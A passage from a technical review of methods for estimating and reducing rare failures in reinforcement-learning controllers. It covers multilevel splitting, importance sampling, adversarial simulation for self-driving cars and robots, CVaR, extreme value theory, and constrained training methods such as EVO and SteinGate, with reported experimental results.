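Multilevel splitting does without a proposal. It breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones:

$$p = P(g > \gamma_1)\,\prod_{k=2}^{K} P(g > \gamma_k \mid g > \gamma_{k-1}),$$

where $g$ is the closeness score and the last threshold, $\gamma_K$, is the failure itself. For the drone, thresholds of 1.28, 2.33, 3.09, 3.72, 4.26 and 4.75 turn a one-in-a-million event into six events with a probability of about one in ten each. At each level, the method keeps the runs that passed the threshold, makes slightly altered copies of them, and measures what share of the copies pass the next one.

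If the runs at each level were independent, an overall accuracy of 10% would require about 5,400 runs per level, or about 32,000 in total. The real number is higher because the copies resemble the runs they came from. Arief and colleagues know of no proof that splitting stays efficient after accounting for this resemblance. A kind of failure can also disappear from the sample if none of the runs leading to it score highly early on. This can happen when a car keeps a generous distance from everyone until it needs its brakes.

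### Episodes with hundreds of steps

Real episodes have a disturbance at every step, and the weight of an episode is the product of the weights of its steps. Suppose a tester shifts each disturbance by half a standard deviation. The average squared weight is $e^{0.25}$, or about 1.3, for one step, which is harmless. For 200 steps it is $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, and a handful of runs dominate the estimate. Liu and Feng give this as the reason most importance-sampling tests of self-driving cars have covered only short scenes with few other road users.

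A better proposal adds disturbances only at the moments when they matter. In the method of Delecki and colleagues, a small neural network takes the current state, such as the pendulum's angle and speed, and outputs the centre and spread of the next disturbance. The method keeps a set of simulated episodes that are at or near failure. In each round, the network generates new episodes, and some of them replace old ones through a random test based on their weights. The network is then refitted to the updated set. Because almost all early episodes are safe, the method treats the boundary between safe and failed as a steep slope, which gives near misses some value.

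The researchers compared four methods on four systems, with 50,000 runs per estimate and ten repetitions. The table gives the average size of the error as a share of the true failure probability.

| | Pendulum | Car at a crosswalk | Aircraft collision avoidance | F-16 ground avoidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures per 100,000 runs | 2.0 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| Steps per episode | 20 | 100 | 40 | 200 |
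| Plain simulation | 81% | 28% | 54% | 74% |
| Cross-entropy method | 53% | 22% | 26% | 113% |
| Reinforcement-learning proposal | 47% | 41% | 91% | 94% |
| State-dependent proposal | 6% | 9% | 18% | 9% |

The reinforcement-learning proposal is the method Corso and colleagues had published two years earlier. It had done well on a pendulum, but here it underestimated the failure probability of both aircraft systems by 91% on average, so a method's good results on small problems may not carry over to larger ones.

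The state-dependent method was the most accurate on all four systems, but the reference probabilities were themselves estimates from ten million plain runs. For the pendulum, those runs contained about 200 failures, so the reference value is uncertain by about 7%. Most of the systems also used conventional controllers, such as a standard rule for keeping a safe distance. The method treats the controller as a black box and could be applied to a neural network, but these results don't show how well it would work on the more irregular failures a network might have.

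Xu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling*, tested a learned policy on a small grid where it had to avoid moving lava. Their adversary updates its estimate of the failure probability after every step, rather than waiting for the episode to end. It needed 552 episodes, about 35 times fewer than the 19,306 needed by plain simulation. Its episodes were longer, however, so it used only about nine times fewer simulated steps. The policy failed about four times in 1,000, which is not very rare.

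### Dense reinforcement learning for vehicle tests

The largest reported reductions in testing for cars come from a University of Michigan group that introduced dense reinforcement learning in 2023. The learning program acts as an adversary, controlling the traffic around the car under test. The curse of rarity described earlier makes such a program hard to train by ordinary methods. According to Mcity, the university's centre for testing automated vehicles, the group removes the long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keeps moments such as another driver running a red light.

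*Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2024), a later paper on the method, describes the steps. Episodes begin in critical states, those from which the estimated chance of a crash is above zero. The program deletes the uncritical states from each episode, joins the remaining ones together, and passes the reward for a crash back along this shortened chain. If only 10 of an episode's 1,000 steps are critical, the reward passes back through 10 steps instead of 1,000.

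The Michigan group tested a real automated vehicle on highway and city test tracks, with simulated traffic around it. They reported that the method made evaluation 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. If the same speedup applied to the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated were needed to show a human-level death rate, the distance would fall to between 2,750 and 275,000 miles.

Such a large saving depends on the initial estimate of which states are critical. If that estimate wrongly puts the chance of a crash at zero in some situation, the traffic never learns to create that crash, and the test may produce a confident underestimate like the one in the drone example.

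### Learning from weaker versions of the same policy

Staged methods need a score for how close a run came to failing. Uesato and colleagues, then at DeepMind, studied the harder case in which the tester knows only whether each run failed. A predictor needs examples of failures to learn which conditions are dangerous, and a good policy provides almost none. After just under 300,000 training episodes, their humanoid robot fell about once in 110,000 episodes.

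Their solution uses the failures of earlier versions of the policy. A policy fails often early in training, and the developer usually already has records of those runs. The researchers trained a neural network on these records to predict the probability of failure $h$ from the starting conditions and the stage of training. They left out the earliest episodes, in which the policy failed at almost everything.

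The predictor only has to estimate how likely the final policy is to fail from each starting condition relative to the others. If a weaker version of the policy fails 1,000 times as often but in the same kinds of situation, its failures still show which starting conditions are the most dangerous. Multiplying every prediction by 1,000 would change neither the ranking of the conditions nor the share of tests each should get.

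For a search, the method draws a large number of possible starting conditions, runs the policy on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until something fails. For an estimate, it uses importance sampling with the proposal

$$q(x) \propto f(x)\sqrt{h(x)}.$$

The square root appears because the tester controls only the start of an episode, and the same start can lead to failure on one run and success on another. The variance of the estimate depends on $\int f(x)^2 h(x)/q(x)\,dx$, and this choice of $q$ minimizes it.

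The experiments used two simulated tasks. In one, a car had to drive around randomly generated race tracks without hitting a wall. In the other, a humanoid with 21 joints had to stay standing from a random initial pose. The search figures below are medians over five policies, and the estimation figures are the number of episodes needed to get within a factor of three of the true probability 95% of the time.

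| Episodes needed | Driving | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one failure, plain simulation | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| Finding one failure, with the predictor | 5 | 33 |
| Estimating the probability, plain simulation | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Estimating the probability, with the predictor | 750 | 15,000 |

The predictor made the search 198 times more efficient for driving and 3,100 times more efficient for the humanoid. Computing time, including the time to train the predictor, fell by factors of 27 and 61, respectively. Plain simulation would have taken 77 hours on average to find one fall by the humanoid.

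The predictor reduced the number of episodes needed to estimate the failure probability by a factor of only about 15 for driving and 34 for the humanoid. A search needs to find only one dangerous pose, but an estimate needs a representative sample of all of them, so a method's search results are a poor guide to how quickly it can measure risk.

A simpler method, replaying the starting conditions that caused failures during training, was less reliable. It often found humanoid falls faster than plain simulation did, but it found none for one of the five policies. A policy can learn to handle the exact cases it failed on and still fail on similar ones.

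Uesato and colleagues also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the humanoid policy from different points in training. After 500,000 test episodes, plain simulation had recorded no failures for 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. The version chosen using the predictor-based estimates was more than three times as reliable as the one chosen using plain simulation. Reliability rose and fell during training, much as the probability of the dangerous move did in the Pong experiment, so the most reliable version was not simply the last one.

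This approach relies on the final policy failing in similar ways to earlier versions. Training could remove the old failures and introduce a new one, perhaps during a fast manoeuvre that earlier versions could not perform. The predictor would then direct tests away from the new failure. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest also running plain simulation, then relying on its results if it finds several failures. This at most doubles the amount of simulation, but it doesn't help if the new failure is too rare for plain simulation to find. The failure rates in the study, roughly one in 1,000 and one in 110,000, were also far above aviation targets.

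### Mapping where a robot arm fails

*ROBOGATE* (Kim, 2026) presents a tool for mapping the conditions in which a robot arm fails to pick up and place an object. Kim, who works at the company that develops the tool, first ran 20,000 simulations on two types of arm, spread evenly over conditions such as the object's weight and how slippery it was. Kim then ran another 10,000 on one of the arms, the Franka Panda, concentrating on conditions where it had succeeded between 30% and 70% of the time. The extra runs only slightly improved a simple model's ability to tell failures from successes. Its score rose from 0.754 to 0.780, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

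The Panda succeeded in 33% of the evenly spread runs, but this is not its success rate in a factory, which handles light objects with a good grip more often than slippery two-kilogram ones. To estimate the factory rate, a buyer would need to know how common each condition is there and weight the runs accordingly, as in importance sampling. Concentrating on the 50% boundary also helps little with a controller that fails once in a million attempts, since it may have no such boundary within normal conditions. The controller in these large runs followed a script, so the map is not direct evidence about learned policies.

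A smaller part of the study did test learned policies. Seven models that control a robot from camera images and written instructions attempted 68 simulated factory tasks, and none completed any of them. The scripted controller completed all 68. One of the seven, a version of NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, had succeeded in 97.65% of trials in the simulator that supplied its final training data.

Kim attributes the difference to the change of simulator, and concludes that high benchmark scores don't predict readiness for a factory. The conclusion is reasonable, but the comparison can't isolate the cause, because the objects, table layouts and cameras changed as well as the physics and rendering. The scripted controller succeeded, so the tasks were possible, but it might have succeeded even if the test passed images to the models incorrectly.

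### Failures that the simulator does not contain

Every method here estimates the probability of failure in the simulator, but the failure that matters may be one nobody thought to simulate. The software that stopped working near a GPS jammer is an example. An adversary that controlled only wind, traffic and sensor noise could not have found that failure, because it could not introduce a jammer.

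A simulator can include the right kind of event but get its frequency wrong, and the probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to that error. In the original drone example, if real gusts vary 10% more than simulated ones, the crash probability is almost eight times higher. Liu and Feng raise the same concern about simulated drivers, because dangerous behaviour by other road users is so rare that even a small absolute error in modelling it can be fatal.

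Testers can check a simulator by comparing it with recordings of ordinary operation, such as how hard drivers brake or how strong the wind is. This catches large errors but may miss important ones. Suppose gusts match the simulator on 99% of flights and vary twice as much on the other 1%. Over all flights, their standard deviation would be only 1.5% higher than in the simulator, which a tester could easily dismiss, but the crash probability would be 87 times higher. Extreme value theory, which the next section introduces, extrapolates from moderately bad events to worse ones, but it too assumes that the worst events follow the same pattern as the recorded ones.

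Developers can also compare the simulator's estimate with real-world failures, though this can only refute the estimate, not confirm it. If the estimate is one crash per million trips and a fleet has three crashes in its first 100,000, the estimate is almost certainly wrong, because the chance of that many crashes would be about one in 6,000. If the fleet has no crashes in 100,000 trips, the record is still far too short to confirm so low a rate.

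A second simulator helps expose behaviour that depends on the details of the first, as the GR00T result may illustrate. But two simulators can leave out the same thing, and agreement between them is weak evidence if their designers worked from the same data. Kim considers real-world validation the critical next step, and plans 500 trials on a physical arm to test whether the simulated boundary between success and failure holds.

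The Michigan tests go further by putting a real car on a real road surface, which removes errors in modelling the vehicle. The other cars are still simulated, so the result depends on how well the simulated drivers represent real ones. The tests also don't test how the car's cameras would perform with a real truck in low sun.

These problems are much less serious for a search than for an estimate. When an adversary finds a crash in simulation, engineers can recreate it on a test track with dummies. If the car crashes there too, they have found a real fault, however inaccurate the rest of the simulator is. They can't check an estimated failure probability of one in a billion this way, because it also depends on all the failures that the search did not find.

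## Training objectives that count rare bad outcomes

When a search in simulation finds a crash, the developer can retrain the policy on similar situations. But if the objective is still expected return, the retrained policy may crash in the same way, because slightly faster ordinary trips can outweigh a rare crash in the average. Researchers have proposed other objectives that limit the average amount of unsafe behaviour or maximize the chance of meeting a target. Others average only the worst episodes, or extrapolate from moderate losses to worse ones.

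### A limit on average cost

The most common alternative is the constrained Markov decision process, which scores safety separately from the task. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward, for example 1 for every step a robot spends in a forbidden area. The total cost of an episode is $C(\tau) = \sum_t c_t$, and the designer sets a cost budget $d$. Training then aims for

$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim p_\pi}[C(\tau)] \le d.$$

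A fast enough policy can make up for a fixed crash penalty, but it can't make up for exceeding the budget.

Most algorithms solve this problem with a Lagrange multiplier $\beta$, which works as a price per unit of cost. The policy trains on the reward $r_t - \beta c_t$, and after each batch of episodes the program adjusts the price:

$$\beta \leftarrow \max\left(0,\ \beta + \eta\,(\hat{C} - d)\right),$$

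where $\hat{C}$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ sets the size of the adjustment. The price rises while the average cost is over budget and falls while it is under. A high final price, as Kushwaha and colleagues point out, means that the policy gives up a lot of reward to reduce cost. The designer has to choose only the budget, and the algorithm finds the penalty.

For a small problem with known rules, a computer can find the best policy exactly by linear programming. Sometimes the best policy has to choose at random. Suppose the limit is one crash in 2,000 trips and the only options are policy A, which crashes once in 1,000 trips, and the slower policy B, which crashes once in a million. The best solution is to toss a coin before each trip to choose between them. This meets the limit almost exactly, but a passenger on an A trip still has a one in 1,000 chance of a crash.

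The multiplier is less dependable for neural networks. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) note in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that it does not guarantee that even the average cost stays within budget. In their example of what such a budget misses, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 episodes out of 100 and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, although each of the ten bad episodes has a cost of four times the budget. Because the multiplier depends only on the average, it would fall, reducing the penalty for unsafe behaviour.

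A budget of $d$ on the average cost per episode rules out some policies. Because costs are never negative, at most a fraction $d/c$ of episodes can have a cost of $c$ or more. With a budget of 25, up to a quarter of episodes can have a cost of 100 or more, which is a very weak limit if 100 represents a wrecked car.

### Counting failures instead of adding up cost

The fault in that example lies in what the cost measures, not in taking an average. Suppose the cost of an episode is 1 if it contains a failure and 0 otherwise. Then

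$$\mathbb{E}[C] = 1 \cdot P(\text{failure}) + 0 \cdot P(\text{no failure}) = P(\text{failure}),$$

and a cost budget of $10^{-6}$ means that at most one episode in a million may fail. This is a chance constraint, a requirement that a bad event have at most a stated probability. The bad event can also be a high total cost. Requiring $P(C > 25) \le 5\%$ would reject the policy above, which exceeds 25 in 10% of episodes. So an expectation can express exactly the kind of requirement that reliability engineers write.

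The expected cost can differ from the probability of failure for two reasons. If a robot can fail several times in one episode, the expected cost is the expected number of failures, which may be higher than the probability of at least one. Ending the episode at the first failure avoids this. Discounting causes a larger error. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash at step 500 is weighted by $0.99^{500}$, which is less than 0.7% of its undiscounted weight. For a drone that plans ten times a second, step 500 comes 50 seconds after take-off.

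Even with both details right, training still has to estimate the crash probability from batches of trips. Suppose the budget is $10^{-6}$ crashes per trip, each batch has 1,000 trips, and the policy crashes once in 100,000 trips, ten times too often. About 99% of batches contain no crash, so the measured crash rate is zero and the multiplier falls slightly. Nearly all the others contain one crash, which puts the measured rate at 1,000 times the budget and raises the multiplier by as much as 999 crash-free batches would lower it.

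These adjustments are correct on average, but almost all the information comes from one batch in a hundred. Like a large crash penalty, a high multiplier has no direct effect on a batch without a crash. Algorithms that store old crashes or train a network to predict cost can reduce this problem, but they still need crashes to store or learn from.

### Maximizing the chance of success

A designer can also make the probability of success the objective. Farhi (2025), in *R2L*, calls this reliable reinforcement learning. The policy should maximize

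$$P_\pi(G \ge \rho),$$

where $G$ is the return and $\rho$ is the least the designer will accept.

Farhi's main application is on-time arrival. For example, suppose one route always takes 28 minutes, while another takes 20 minutes nine times in ten and 60 minutes otherwise.

| | Steady route | Variable route |
|---|---|---|
| Average time | 28 minutes | 24 minutes |
| Chance of arriving within 30 minutes | 100% | 90% |
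| Chance of arriving within 25 minutes | 0% | 90% |

A policy that minimizes average travel time takes the variable route. The steady route is the most reliable if 30 minutes are allowed, but the variable route is the most reliable if only 25 are.

The best route therefore depends on how much time is left. Suppose the two routes part at a junction halfway through a longer journey. A driver who reaches it with 30 minutes left should turn one way, and a driver who was delayed and has only 25 should turn the other. A policy that is given only the car's position cannot make this distinction. Farhi therefore includes in the state the return still needed to reach the target. After each step, the program subtracts from this amount the reward just earned, or in the routing problem, subtracts the time just spent from the time left. The policy then earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the target and 0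 otherwise, so its expected return is its probability of success.

This turns the problem into an ordinary one that existing algorithms can solve. In Q-learning, which keeps an estimate $Q$ for every action in every situation, the update becomes

$$Q(s,a,\rho) \leftarrow Q(s,a,\rho) + \eta\left[\gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a',\rho - r) - Q(s,a,\rho)\right],$$

where $s'$ is the next situation and $Q$ stays fixed at 1 once there is nothing left to earn. Strictly, $Q$ is a probability only if $\gamma = 1$. Farhi used 0.99, so a journey of eight road links that always arrived on time would score 0.92, and the method slightly favours routes with fewer links.

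Farhi tested the method on a grid of 25 junctions with random travel times. At the central junction, the learned policy turned one way with less than about 17 units of time left and another way with more. From the far corner, increasing the available time from 20 units to 23 raised the chance of arriving on time from below 50% to close to 100%. Larger grids took much longer to train, and a 60-by-60 grid needed about 800 million steps and 16.5 hours. Farhi acknowledges that the extra number in the state makes large problems harder, and that the framework assumes known travel-time distributions.

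None of these experiments involved a rare failure. If success means finishing a trip without a crash, policy A scores 0.999 and policy B scores 0.999999. Telling them apart takes as many trips as with any other objective.

The objective also ignores how bad a failure is. A driver with 15 minutes left will be late on either route, so arriving five minutes late and 45 minutes late both score zero. This may be acceptable for a deadline. But if success means "no collision", a car that can no longer avoid one scores the same whether or not it brakes. A designer who wants it to brake needs an objective that also measures severity.

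### Averaging the worst episodes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average outcome in a stated worst fraction of episodes, such as the worst 10%. In the example where 90 episodes have zero cost and ten have a cost of 100, the worst 10% average 100, so a CVaR limit of 25 would reject the policy. Tetteh and Fleming compare constrained training methods by their CVaR over the worst ten of 100 test episodes.

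Sorting episodes is easy when testing a finished policy, but during training the worst 10% keeps changing. A formula that Rockafellar and Uryasev published in 2000 makes this manageable. For a cost $C$ and a tail fraction $\alpha$,

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_b \left\{\, b + \frac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C - b)^+\big] \right\},$$

where $(C-b)^+$ is the amount by which the cost exceeds $b$, or zero if it doesn't. The best value of $b$ is the border of the tail, the cost that only the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes exceed. For the worst 20% in the same example, the best $b$ is 0 and the formula gives $10/0.2 = 50$. This is correct, because half of those episodes cost 100 and half cost nothing.

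Training can alternate between updating the policy with $b$ fixed and readjusting $b$. The policy update reduces the average excess, which is an ordinary expectation when $b$ is fixed. The policy needs the cost accumulated so far as an input, just as Farhi's driver needs to know the time left. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) notes that the best policy for CVaR generally depends on the history of the episode.

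A more direct method modifies the REINFORCE update so that only the worst episodes count:

$$\Delta\theta = \eta\,\frac{1}{\alpha N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[R(\tau_i) \le \hat{q}_\alpha]\,\big(R(\tau_i) - \hat{q}_\alpha\big)\sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(u_t^i \mid x_t^i).$$

Here $\hat{q}_\alpha$ is the return at the upper edge of the tail. Episodes with higher returns drop out of the sum, and the update makes the actions taken in episodes with lower returns less likely. The policy learns what to avoid but gets no direct examples of what works, a problem researchers call "blindness to success".

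*Return Capping* (2025) proposes keeping all the episodes and limiting how much a high return can count. Other researchers have mixed a risk-neutral policy with a cautious one, which works mainly when both would choose the same action in most situations. These methods waste less data, but they don't add crashes to the training data if none occurred.

### What CVaR does to a one-in-a-million failure

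If a failure is the worst possible outcome and its probability $p$ is less than $\alpha$, it falls entirely within the tail. It makes up a fraction $p/\alpha$ of the tail, compared with $p$ of all episodes. CVaR therefore gives it $1/\alpha$ times the weight it has in expected return, which is the largest increase any event can get. At the 10% level, a crash counts ten times as much.

CVaR is sometimes enough to correct the ranking. With a crash scored at −1,000, crashes make up 1% of the worst 10% of policy A's trips, which average 91 points. The worst 10% of policy B's trips average almost exactly 100, so CVaR ranks B first where expected return ranked A first. But suppose a third policy earns 102 points on a normal trip and crashes once in 100,000 trips. Its worst 10% average 101.9, so CVaR ranks it above B, although it crashes ten times as often. Each policy's normal trips all score the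 same in this example, so the only effect of CVaR is to give crashes ten times as much weight.

Normal trips on real roads vary. The worst 10% of a million trips is 100,000 trips, and if the policy crashes once in a million trips, the other 99,999 are just slow. Improving each of those by about a hundredth of a point would offset the crash's effect on the score.

A smaller $\alpha$ gives the crash more weight but leaves less data for each update. According to *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), only about $\alpha N$ of $N$ episodes contribute to an update, while the size of the ideal update does not depend on $\alpha$. The table shows the trade-off for a one-in-a-million crash.

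| Tail fraction $\alpha$ | Weight of the crash in the average | Episodes needed to have 100 in the tail |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | All of it | 100 million |

If CVaR averages over the worst 0.1% of episodes, nine out of ten batches of 100,000 episodes would still contain no crash. Averaging over the worst one in a million would take 100 million new episodes for every update. CVaR is a sensible objective for failures that happen a few times in a hundred episodes. For the failure rates that aircraft or large car fleets require, it needs either far more data or some way to estimate the part of the tail missing from the data.

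### Extrapolating from moderate losses

Extreme value theory offers such a guess, and meteorologists and financial analysts already use it for events worse than any on record. Its central result here, the Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem, concerns the amount by which losses exceed a high threshold $u$. As the threshold rises, the distribution of these excesses approaches a generalized Pareto distribution, which has only two adjustable numbers:

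$$P(X > u + x) \approx P(X > u)\left(1 + \frac{\xi x}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}.$$

The scale $\sigma$ sets the typical size of an excess, and the shape $\xi$ determines how quickly larger excesses become rare. If $\xi$ is positive, very large losses remain fairly likely. If $\xi$ is zero, the bracketed term becomes $e^{-x/\sigma}$. If $\xi$ is negative, losses have a maximum.

Suppose a car needs to brake harder than 5 m/s² on 1% of trips, with $\sigma = 1$ m/s², and cannot brake harder than 10 m/s². On what fraction of trips will it need to brake harder than it can?

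| Shape $\xi$ | Trips that demand more than 10 m/s² |
|---|---|
| −0.2 | None |
| 0 | 1 in 15,000 |
| 0.2 | 1 in 3,200 |

With 20 recorded excesses, the standard error of $\xi$ is about 0.22, which is too large to distinguish reliably between these rows. Reducing the error to 0.02 would take about 2,500 excesses, or 250,000 trips. That is fewer trips than plain counting would take for a one-in-a-million event, but only if the formula is right.

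The theorem assumes that the losses are independent and come from one unchanging distribution with a regular tail, and that the threshold is high enough. Applying it to a controller also assumes that the worst events are larger versions of the moderate ones. This is plausible for hard braking, but it fails for a network that drives smoothly until it misreads an unusual coat, because no moderate losses lead up to that collision.

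*Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somayaji, Wang and colleagues, 2023) builds the Pareto formula into the critic, a second network that predicts the future return of each action. This critic predicts a whole distribution of returns, using ordinary estimates below the 96% level of losses and a Pareto tail above it, with separate $\xi$ and $\sigma$ for each situation and action. The policy then optimizes CVaR at the 5% level.

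Fitting a Pareto formula to the tail of the losses provably makes estimates of extreme losses less variable, provided that the formula describes the tail and the threshold is known, but the estimates can still be wrong. The program fits each tail to losses sampled from the critic's own predictions, so the fitted tail won't include a danger the critic has never learned about.

In the tests, simulated robots had to stay within a limit on speed or body angle. Each step over the limit had a 5% chance of a large penalty. The next table compares the method with three other risk-averse methods.

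| Robot | Steps over the limit, Pareto tail | Steps over the limit, other methods |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (running) | 2.9% | 17% to 41% |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3.7% | 11% to 56% |
| Walker (two legs) | 3.0% | 15% to 20% |

The method greatly reduced risky behaviour. Its total reward nearly matched the best on the running robot but was the lowest of the four methods on the other two robots. Somayaji and colleagues describe the 5% penalties as "very rare risks", but the penalties weren't very rare in training. A robot that spent 50 steps over the limit had a 92% chance of at least one penalty, and episodes could last 1,000 steps. The experiment shows that the method learns well from an occasional penalty, but it doesn't test whether the method can extrapolate to an event that never occurred in training.

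Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same theory to a cost budget. Their method, EVO, adds a safety margin to the limit on average cost:

$$\mathbb{E}[C] + \frac{\sigma}{\xi}\left[(1-s)^{-\xi} - 1\right] \le d.$$

In the fitted tail, a share $s$ of the excesses fall below the second term. If $\xi$ is close to 0, $\sigma$ is 10 and $s$ is 90%, the margin is 23, so with a budget of 25 the average cost can be at most 2. EVO also replays episodes with extreme costs or rewards more often, so that the policy learns more from them.

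EVO meets the theorem's conditions only loosely. The theorem requires a high threshold, but EVO uses the average cost, which a large share of episodes may exceed. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that the Pareto formula can fit poorly when extreme costs are not clearly separated from normal ones. They show that it fits their recorded costs better than a bell curve does, but this is little evidence about costs beyond those they recorded.

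In the main experiments, EVO fitted the tail with a sample size of 20, and the policy changed after every update. To get more data, EVO reuses episodes from earlier versions of the policy and multiplies each cost by how much more or less likely its action has become under the current policy. This gives the correct average but distorts the tail. If an old episode cost 100 and its action is now half as likely, EVO treats it as an episode that cost 50, when it should keep the cost at 100 and give the episode half the weight.

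Gao and colleagues report "zero constraint violations" during training, but their theorem and graphs concern the average cost, so individual episodes can still exceed the budget. Training lasted ten million steps, or around 10,000 full-length episodes, which is too few to reveal a one-in-a-million failure or to confirm that the fitted tail predicts such failures.

### Comparing costs with a safe reference

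SteinGate, the method of Chemingui and colleagues, measures how far the costs of recent episodes depart from an acceptable distribution, without fitting a tail. The designer writes this distribution rather than taking it from a policy known to be safe. It specifies how many episodes should have no cost, how many may exceed the budget, and how the rest should be spread in between.

The method relies on the bound

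$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[h(C)] \le \mathbb{E}_{p}[h(C)] + B \cdot D(q, p).$$

Here $q$ is the policy's true cost distribution and $p$ is the reference distribution. The function $h$ rises from 0 to 1 with cost, and can be a smoothed indicator that the cost exceeds the budget. $D$ is a Stein discrepancy, a measure of the distance between two distributions that can be computed using only samples from one and a formula for the other. The constant $B$ depends on $h$ and $p$. If the policy's cost distribution is close to the reference, its risk cannot be much higher than the risk the designer accepted.

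After each batch, the program estimates the right-hand side. If the estimate is below a set limit, the program uses the next update to increase reward. Otherwise, it uses the update only to reduce cost, so it needs no multiplier to weigh reward against cost.

The bound doesn't assume any shape for the tail, but the method's guarantee holds only if the episodes are roughly independent, each update changes the policy only slightly, and the program gives the discrepancy enough weight. The method also treats every cost above the budget as equal to the budget. With a budget of 25, episodes with costs of 26 and 1,000 count the same, so the method, like Farhi's objective, doesn't distinguish between mild and severe failures.

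A bigger difficulty is that $q$ is unknown. The experiments used 16 or 40 episodes per update. With 16, the paper's error formula implies that the estimated shares of cost-free and over-budget episodes could be off by a combined 0.77 at 95% confidence, a large error given that no share can exceed 1. The practical version also skips the bound and uses the average risk score of recent episodes if that average is no higher than the reference's and essentially none of those episodes was over budget. A policy that exceeds its budget once in 1,000 episodes has a 98% chance of staying within budget for 16 episodes, so the program would often rely on a sample average that hides rare failures.

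Chemingui and colleagues compared SteinGate with EVO and with CPO, a standard method that limits average cost. In the goal tasks, a simple robot or a car had to reach targets while avoiding hazards, and in the circle tasks it had to drive in a circle without leaving a safe area. The table gives the share of episodes that stayed within budget during the last fifth of training, followed by the average return in those episodes.

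| Task | CPO | EVO | SteinGate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot, goal | 25.8%, 19.2 | 98.8%, 3.7 | 98.7%, 9.8 |
| Car, goal | 25.7%, 22.9 | 99.7%, 3.2 | 99.8%, 12.7 |
| Robot, circle | 77.5%, 47.2 | 99.0%, 44.3 | 99.2%, 46.2 |
| Car, circle | 57.8%, 18.2 | 99.5%, 15.6 | 99.7%, 16.8 |

Both tail methods kept far more episodes within budget than CPO did. They still exceeded it in 0.2% to 1.3% of episodes, so the results are evidence about failures that occur in around one episode in a hundred, not one in a million. The comparison with EVO may be somewhat unfair, because its published code did not document several settings and Chemingui and colleagues had to choose them.

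The return lost in exchange for this safety varied with the task. In the circle tasks, both methods achieved at least 85% of CPO's return. In the goal tasks, SteinGate achieved a little over half of CPO's return, and EVO achieved less than a fifth.

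## Whether the tail can be reduced without giving up the task

Losing half or four fifths of the return may leave a policy too slow to be useful. In the extreme case, the robot hardly does anything. *BCPPO* (Hou, Chen and Rui, 2026) compared seven training methods on a simulated goal task. The method with the lowest cost in its worst episodes had an average return of −0.01, while the other six had returns between 10 and 25.

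Tetteh and Fleming therefore judge safety and return together. They call a policy tail-safe if the average cost of its worst 10% of episodes is within the cost budget. They consider the tail controllable if training can produce a tail-safe policy with a return comparable to that of less safe policies on the same task. They set no fixed threshold for "comparable" because reward scales differ between tasks.

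### Five standard methods on navigation tasks

In the navigation tasks, a simulated robot had 1,000 steps to reach goals or press buttons among hazards, and the layout changed every episode. Each rule the robot broke on a step, for example by being in a hazard, added 1 to its violation count. The limit was 25 per episode.

The researchers trained five widely used algorithms, all of which limit average cost, for a million steps. They ran each final policy for 100 episodes and averaged the costs of the ten episodes with the highest cost.

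| Task | Algorithm | Return | Average cost | Worst 10% | Worst 10% as a multiple of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, level 1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 | 4.6 |
| Goal, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 | 4.4 |
| Goal, level 1 | FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 | 5.4 |
| Goal, level 1 | PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 | 9.2 |
| Goal, level 1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 | 5.6 |
| Goal, level 2 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 7.9 | 87 | 350 | 14.0 |
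| Goal, level 2 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 51 | 455 | 18.2 |
| Button, level 1 | FOCOPS | 11.1 | 86 | 246 | 9.8 |
| Button, level 1 | TRPO-Lagrangian | 5.2 | 79 | 353 | 14.1 |

None of these policies is safe in the tail, and only CPO kept even its average cost within the budget. That average was 19, and almost three quarters of it came from the worst tenth of episodes. CPO also did very little of the task, yet its worst episodes had about the same cost as those of policies with nearly nine times its return.

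Of the 175 policies Hou and colleagues trained, 18 met the cost budget on average but exceeded it in the tail. The rest either met both limits or broke both, since the average cost of the worst episodes can't be lower than the overall average. These counts give only a rough idea of how common the pattern is, because each policy had just 20 test episodes, which makes the "worst 5%" a single episode, and the cost was artificial and did not represent a physical hazard.

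### Stricter constraints made the robot useless first

Tetteh and Fleming then tried four stricter kinds of constraint, in 38 training runs with different settings:

- Feasibility gating trains a network to predict whether the robot can still avoid a violation. In its basic form, the policy pursues reward where the answer is yes and only tries to reduce danger elsewhere.
- Budget as state tells the policy how much of its cost budget is left, and replaces the reward with a penalty once the budget is spent.
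- A tail-driven multiplier sets the price of cost from the last ten training episodes, using either the worst of them or their average plus a multiple of their spread.
- A quantile critic predicts a range of possible future costs for each action, and the policy pays a penalty based on the highest ones.

All four kinds failed in the same way. On the level 1 goal task, stronger penalties pushed the return towards zero, while the worst 10% of episodes still had an average cost above about 130 and often got worse. On the button task, where only the last two kinds were tested, the return was again close to zero and the worst 10% had an average cost between 200 and 420.

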